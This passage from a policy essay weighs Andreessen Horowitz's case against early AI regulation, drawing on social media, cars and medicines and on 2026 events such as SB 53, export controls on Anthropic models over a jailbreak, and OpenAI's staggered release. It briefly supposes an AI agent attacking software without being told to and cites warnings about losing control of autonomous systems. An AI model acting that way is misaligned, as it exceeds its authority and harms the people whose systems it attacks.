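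None of these measures created a new regulator. FedRAMP has its own office and board, but they are part of the existing federal purchasing system. FedRAMP is also the closest to a licence, because a provider normally needs authorisation to sell to a federal agency, but a company with no federal customers can ignore it. HIPAA and the two financial regimes require no approval before launch. But DORA goes beyond regulating use, since a supplier can come under oversight solely because too many banks rely on it.

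Waiting to regulate cloud computing did fairly little harm. The customers were mostly businesses and agencies that could understand a contract, the failures were visible, and engineers could usually repair them within hours or days.

### Social media and the cost of waiting

Critics of waiting point to social media instead. At the May 2023 hearing where Altman asked for regulation, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and had to act on AI before the dangers became real. On this view, governments held back while a few companies hooked a generation of children, and when governments finally acted, the companies were rich and entrenched. Perault raised the objection with his colleagues on the a16z podcast in January 2026, saying that some people think wait-and-see has been tried and didn't work.

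Ramaswamy answered that nobody could have done better at the start. He asked listeners what they would have regulated in 1998, in 2000, or at the launch of Facebook's college version. He called it "kind of a fairy tale" to claim that anyone could have foreseen at the outset how people would use and misuse social media.

Casado said the comparison itself was wrong. He argued that social media is a use of the internet, and that no sensible person thinks the internet should never have existed because of it. He allowed that children or political systems may need protection, and that one could even say governments "were not aggressive enough". But he saw that as an argument for stricter rules on use, whereas he considered the AI debate to be about restricting core research.

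Ramaswamy is right about a good deal. No legislator in 1998 could have written sensible rules for a recommendation feed. But Congress did pass a privacy law to protect children online that year, COPPA. And in July 2006, before Facebook was open to the general public, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries that took federal internet subsidies restrict children's access to social networks. Members feared that adults would use the networks to find children to abuse. The bill died in the Senate and would probably have made a clumsy law, but the danger was real, and twenty years later it was central to a jury trial in New Mexico.

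Critics can argue, without expecting perfect foresight, that governments should have acted once the warning signs appeared. The firm's own position is that governments should act when risks emerge. In the United States, they mostly failed to do so. The Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. McCune comes close to admitting this failure when he writes that lawmakers "couldn't—or wouldn't" rein in a few powerful platforms, and now treat every new technology as if it were one of them.

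One example in McCune's essay also fits poorly with the firm's argument against a new regulator. He says that the slow arrival of coherent oversight held back early American aviation, including its safety, until the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. McCune objects to patchwork rules and lists restrictive licensing among the problems, but the solution he describes created a new national regulator and required airlines to get a certificate from it, a form of licence, for their routes.

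### The regulators and the trials

Australia created a new regulator in 2015, eleven years after Facebook's launch. The Children's eSafety Commissioner, now called the eSafety Commissioner, at first dealt mainly with complaints about children being bullied online. Parliament later extended the office's role to adults and gave it power to order the removal of some material within 24 hours. Since December 2025 it has also enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that don't take reasonable steps to prevent such accounts. By mid-January 2026 platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, which shows that the law affected the companies. It will take longer to find out whether children are better off.

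Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 put an existing regulator, Ofcom, which already oversaw broadcasting and telecoms, in charge of online safety. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The main duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children's safety in July. A service doesn't need Ofcom's approval to open, but it must assess the risk of illegal content, and assess it again before any significant change to its design or operation.

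Casado's answer does not easily account for that last duty. Social media is a use of the internet, as he says, but Britain put duties on the companies that design the services as well as punishing users who do harm, and some of those duties apply before a new feature reaches anyone. SB 1047 had a similar structure, in that developers assessed the risk themselves and no official approved the result. If rules like these count as rules on use, then "use" includes a good deal of product development, and the firm's principle forbids less than it seems to.

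American courts reached a similar result under older law. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay the state $375 million. The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children through its services, according to ASIS International's *Two Juries Hold Social Media Companies Liable for Harming Minors* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that state investigators had gone undercover to build the case and that the attorney general planned to ask the court in May to order Meta to change its systems.

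A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their services to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). It awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million, with Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question (Good Morning America, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Thousands of similar suits are pending.

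The firm can rightly point to these verdicts as proof that general law reaches new technology without a new agency. But they were the first of their kind, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), and Instagram was more than fifteen years old by then. Part of the delay came from Section 230, which made claims about what users post very hard to bring, so the plaintiffs in Los Angeles built their case around the design of the services. Because Congress had limited liability in this way, social media is a poor test of whether ordinary liability works without government interference. A verdict against a design is also a rule about how to build a product, even if it comes after the harm.

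### How strong the evidence of harm is

Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does, so it is unclear how much harm the delay in regulating it caused. In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face about twice the risk of poor mental health. This is a correlation, and it may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones.

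Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Survey results can vary greatly with the questions and controls a researcher picks, so they ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Their measure covered all digital technology, including television and games, and might hide a larger effect of social media on some children.

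Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) came closer to showing cause and effect in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. They found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect that other research finds for losing a job. This was the college version of Facebook that Ramaswamy mentioned. If the study is right, some of the harm began almost immediately, but economists didn't detect it until the 2020s, which partly supports his point about foresight.

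Experiments in which people give up social media have produced small and mixed results. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and found that their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had included very short breaks, when people may feel worse because they miss the apps, and that the longer experiments do show a benefit. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in late 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population.

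The average effect can be small even if a minority of users are seriously harmed. The Los Angeles jury decided one woman's case, so its verdict is weak evidence about teenagers in general. The exploitation claims in New Mexico hardly depend on this research, because no survey is needed to show that a child is harmed when an adult uses a platform to find and abuse them.

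## Whether the record applies to AI

The history of the web, phones and the cloud can guide AI policy only if AI resembles them in the ways that let governments wait to regulate without much harm. On the a16z podcast, Perault asked why cars and aircraft aren't better comparisons, and Casado answered that the rules depend on where a computer is used. That answer works for a model inside a car or a pacemaker, because a regulator already covers the whole product, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, which its developer releases for thousands of uses. No aviation or medical regulator is responsible for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, when it writes software or sends emails for paying customers.

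### Cars, medicines and computers

In a July 2024 podcast, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz compared early AI rules to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," he said. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the podcast at length.

Cars roughly followed that course. The United States had no federal safety standards for new cars until the late 1960s, by which time crashes had killed more than a million Americans. Even then, Congress didn't require manufacturers to get a licence. They certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the regulator can order a recall of cars that don't. Aircraft rules are stricter, because the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a design before an airliner carries passengers. So a critic who compares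 AI with cars is asking for duties on builders and perhaps a new regulator, but not for a rule that builders get permission first.

Medicines are a harder case for the firm. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. No law had required a safety test. The government could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. A year later Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Existing law was nearly useless, but Congress did wait, learn what was wrong and write a rule to fit, as Casado recommends. Those who fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon expect that waiting in this way would lead to far more deaths.

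To choose between these models, the economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make a company careful. It often isn't enough if the company can't pay for the harm. A company with $50 million in assets can pay for only 1 percent of a $5 billion accident, so it may take too little care to prevent one. Lawsuits also deter poorly when victims can't work out whom to sue. But they work better than regulation when companies understand the risk better than officials do, and they are cheaper to run because courts act only after something goes wrong.

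For AI, these considerations only partly support the firm's argument. Developers do know more about their models than officials, and a lawsuit is often a reasonable remedy for fraud or discrimination, but not for mass deaths. Small companies are also the least able to pay for the harm they cause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It could at least raise the money to pay for a very large accident, which a startup couldn't do, though most startups build nothing that dangerous.

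Critics also argue that AI systems can act in ways nobody chose. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, and wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models. One co-author was Dawn Song, whom Casado cites for the view that marginal risk is still an open question. She evidently thinks governments should prepare for licensing even while that question is open.

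### Success and its causes

Even if computing had grown up without a regulator, its success wouldn't show that the lack of one was the reason. American aircraft makers and drug companies also came to lead the world, even though the government had to approve their products before sale. The successful industries may instead share a huge home market, public research money and plentiful capital.

Supporters of regulation can easily make the same mistake. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to about 5.5 in 1966 with no federal safety standards for cars, so the further fall to about 1.3 in recent years does not by itself show that regulation worked. Measuring a rule's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the firm's history offers almost no such comparisons. The history also covers only successes, because failed technologies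 are not counted as platform shifts.

Better evidence for the firm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked apps in Google's store around the time the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half. The study couldn't fully rule out other causes, and it didn't weigh the lost apps against the gain in privacy. Still, it measured entry before and after a rule and found the kind of damage to small developers that the firm predicts. The rule was a general law of the sort the firm usually prefers, rather than a licence or a rule specific to one technology.

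### Marginal risk in 2026

In 2024, Casado gave GPT-2 and election deepfakes as examples of misplaced alarm. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in half of the cases and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

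Both examples count against the people who made the forecasts, but they provide little evidence about later models, which can do far more than GPT-2. Song complained of rushed, ad hoc proposals, as Casado did, but she drew a different lesson from the shortage of evidence. Fortune reported that her own proposal included better ways to monitor the harms of AI after release. The companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so if lawmakers must wait for proof of marginal risk and developers need not disclose anything, that proof may be slow to arrive.

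Companies do publish some of it by choice. When OpenAI announced its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it said the model's strongest gains were in cybersecurity. Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that, in tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit, a way of using a flaw to attack, but didn't produce a working one. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety policy. That supports Andreessen Horowitz's argument a little, because in the test the model was a better tool for a familiar kind of attack. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and decided what to publish.

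An AI agent that attacked somebody's software without being told to would be a harder case for the firm. Regulating use starts from a person who does something harmful, and here the harmful choice would come from the model. Courts could still hold someone responsible. An American court convicted Robert Morris over a computer worm he released in 1988, though it spread much further than he intended. But if the fault lay in how somebody built or tested the agent, the useful duty would be one on developers and testers. The firm could fairly reply that Casado's own example of a new kind of risk is a system its makers can't contain, and that an agent they can still switch off doesn't meet that description.

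Familiar kinds of attack would never pass Casado's test, no matter how many of them AI made possible. That seems a good reason to use the ordinary definition of marginal risk, even if better security, rather than rules for developers, turned out to be the right response to a surge in such attacks.

### State laws on frontier models

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, without waiting for proof of marginal risk. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million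 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. It also creates a new AI oversight office within the state's financial regulator, though neither state requires a licence.

In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune objected that disclosure rules like SB 53 look innocuous but favour whoever has the most lawyers. SB 53's revenue threshold meets most of this objection, since a startup below it is exempt from the main duties. In the same piece, Perault doubted that an impact assessment would prevent much fraud. He is probably right, but SB 53 is about catastrophes rather than fraud, and its incident reports could provide some of the evidence Casado wants before anyone writes further rules.

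### The June order and two sets of models

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public launch. They could also help the government choose those partners. The order spread this work among existing agencies and created no new regulator.

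Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

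The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic responded with an ordinary marginal-risk argument, saying that the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, said in an account quoted by Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* that the results were more useful to defenders than to attackers.

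On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

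OpenAI's case was legally different. In late June the White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to customers whom the government had approved. OpenAI agreed and called the step voluntary but said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default, according to Roytburg and Nolan. It sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model. The general release followed on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

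### What is voluntary

In June, export controls required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, and the department could decide who received them. This was a licensing regime by any ordinary definition, though it lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the White House's request, but that request came about two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market.

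The White House official also told Axios that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The text is narrower than that. It says only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. Those powers include export control, which the government also used on encryption in the 1990s. So the licence came from existing law, which the firm wants governments to rely on, and required no new regulator.

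The framework is officially voluntary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies on 4 August, and that those at the meeting agreed to it. The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Adam Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in the title of a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and he noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who could see it.

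Whether Conner's label fits depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The framework is a testing service if the company can still release its model on schedule without penalty, but it is effectively a licence if the company can expect export controls. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's original AI policy and later became a critic, argued in June that the administration had already created an involuntary system and that nobody knew what a company had to do to pass. The June events make his reading plausible, but they predate the finished framework, which is hard to classify because outsiders can't read it.

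Congress could settle the matter by statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft that Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the Great American AI Act. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed her own framework. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

### The charge of inconsistency

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accuses the firm's founders of dropping their principles once their candidate was in power. Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump in 2024 partly because of Biden's AI policy. According to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, Andreessen had suggested that Biden's approach would bring a tyranny worse than anything the communists or fascists imagined. Trump's government then went much further than Biden's, forcing a company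 to withdraw models it was already selling. On 29 June Masnick wrote that he could find no public sign that either man regretted backing Trump.

Masnick describes Biden's 2023 order as a request for voluntary testing, but it also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. He is right that it gave officials no power to stop a release. His evidence about the founders is weaker, because it consists of their silence over about two weeks. The investor he quotes defending the Anthropic shutdown, David Sacks, isn't a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Thierer shares the firm's general view and still objected to the shutdown, saying in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become taking down Anthropic.

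The June controls clearly fail a standard that the firm's own policy staff had set. In their conversation, apparently recorded before the June order, Perault said that he hears "licensing" whenever a developer must reach a government benchmark score before release. He was wary even of voluntary certification if it gave companies that pass legal protection that startups would struggle to earn. McCune warned that the ten biggest labs could write the benchmarks, get a regulator to approve them and so shut out new competitors.

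Perault and McCune both accepted some role for government. Perault suggested that CAISI offer several affordable benchmarks, so that startups could test their models and customers could compare the results. McCune thought that making CAISI permanent would be fairly uncontroversial. That would give AI its own permanent public body, but one that couldn't block a release. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z also asks Congress for a federal AI law.

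The August framework partly supports their warning about large companies. The White House meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Nolan reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that officials hadn't briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Few startups could keep a team of engineers in Washington, as OpenAI did. Anthropic's size didn't protect it, but did help it negotiate its way back.

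Much of this disadvantage comes from secrecy, however, so a published law needn't create it. A startup can read SB 53 and see from the revenue threshold that the law's main duties don't apply to it, which it can't do with a classified benchmark. The firm has put more effort into opposing laws like SB 53, but by its own reasoning about startups, the unpublished framework should worry it more.
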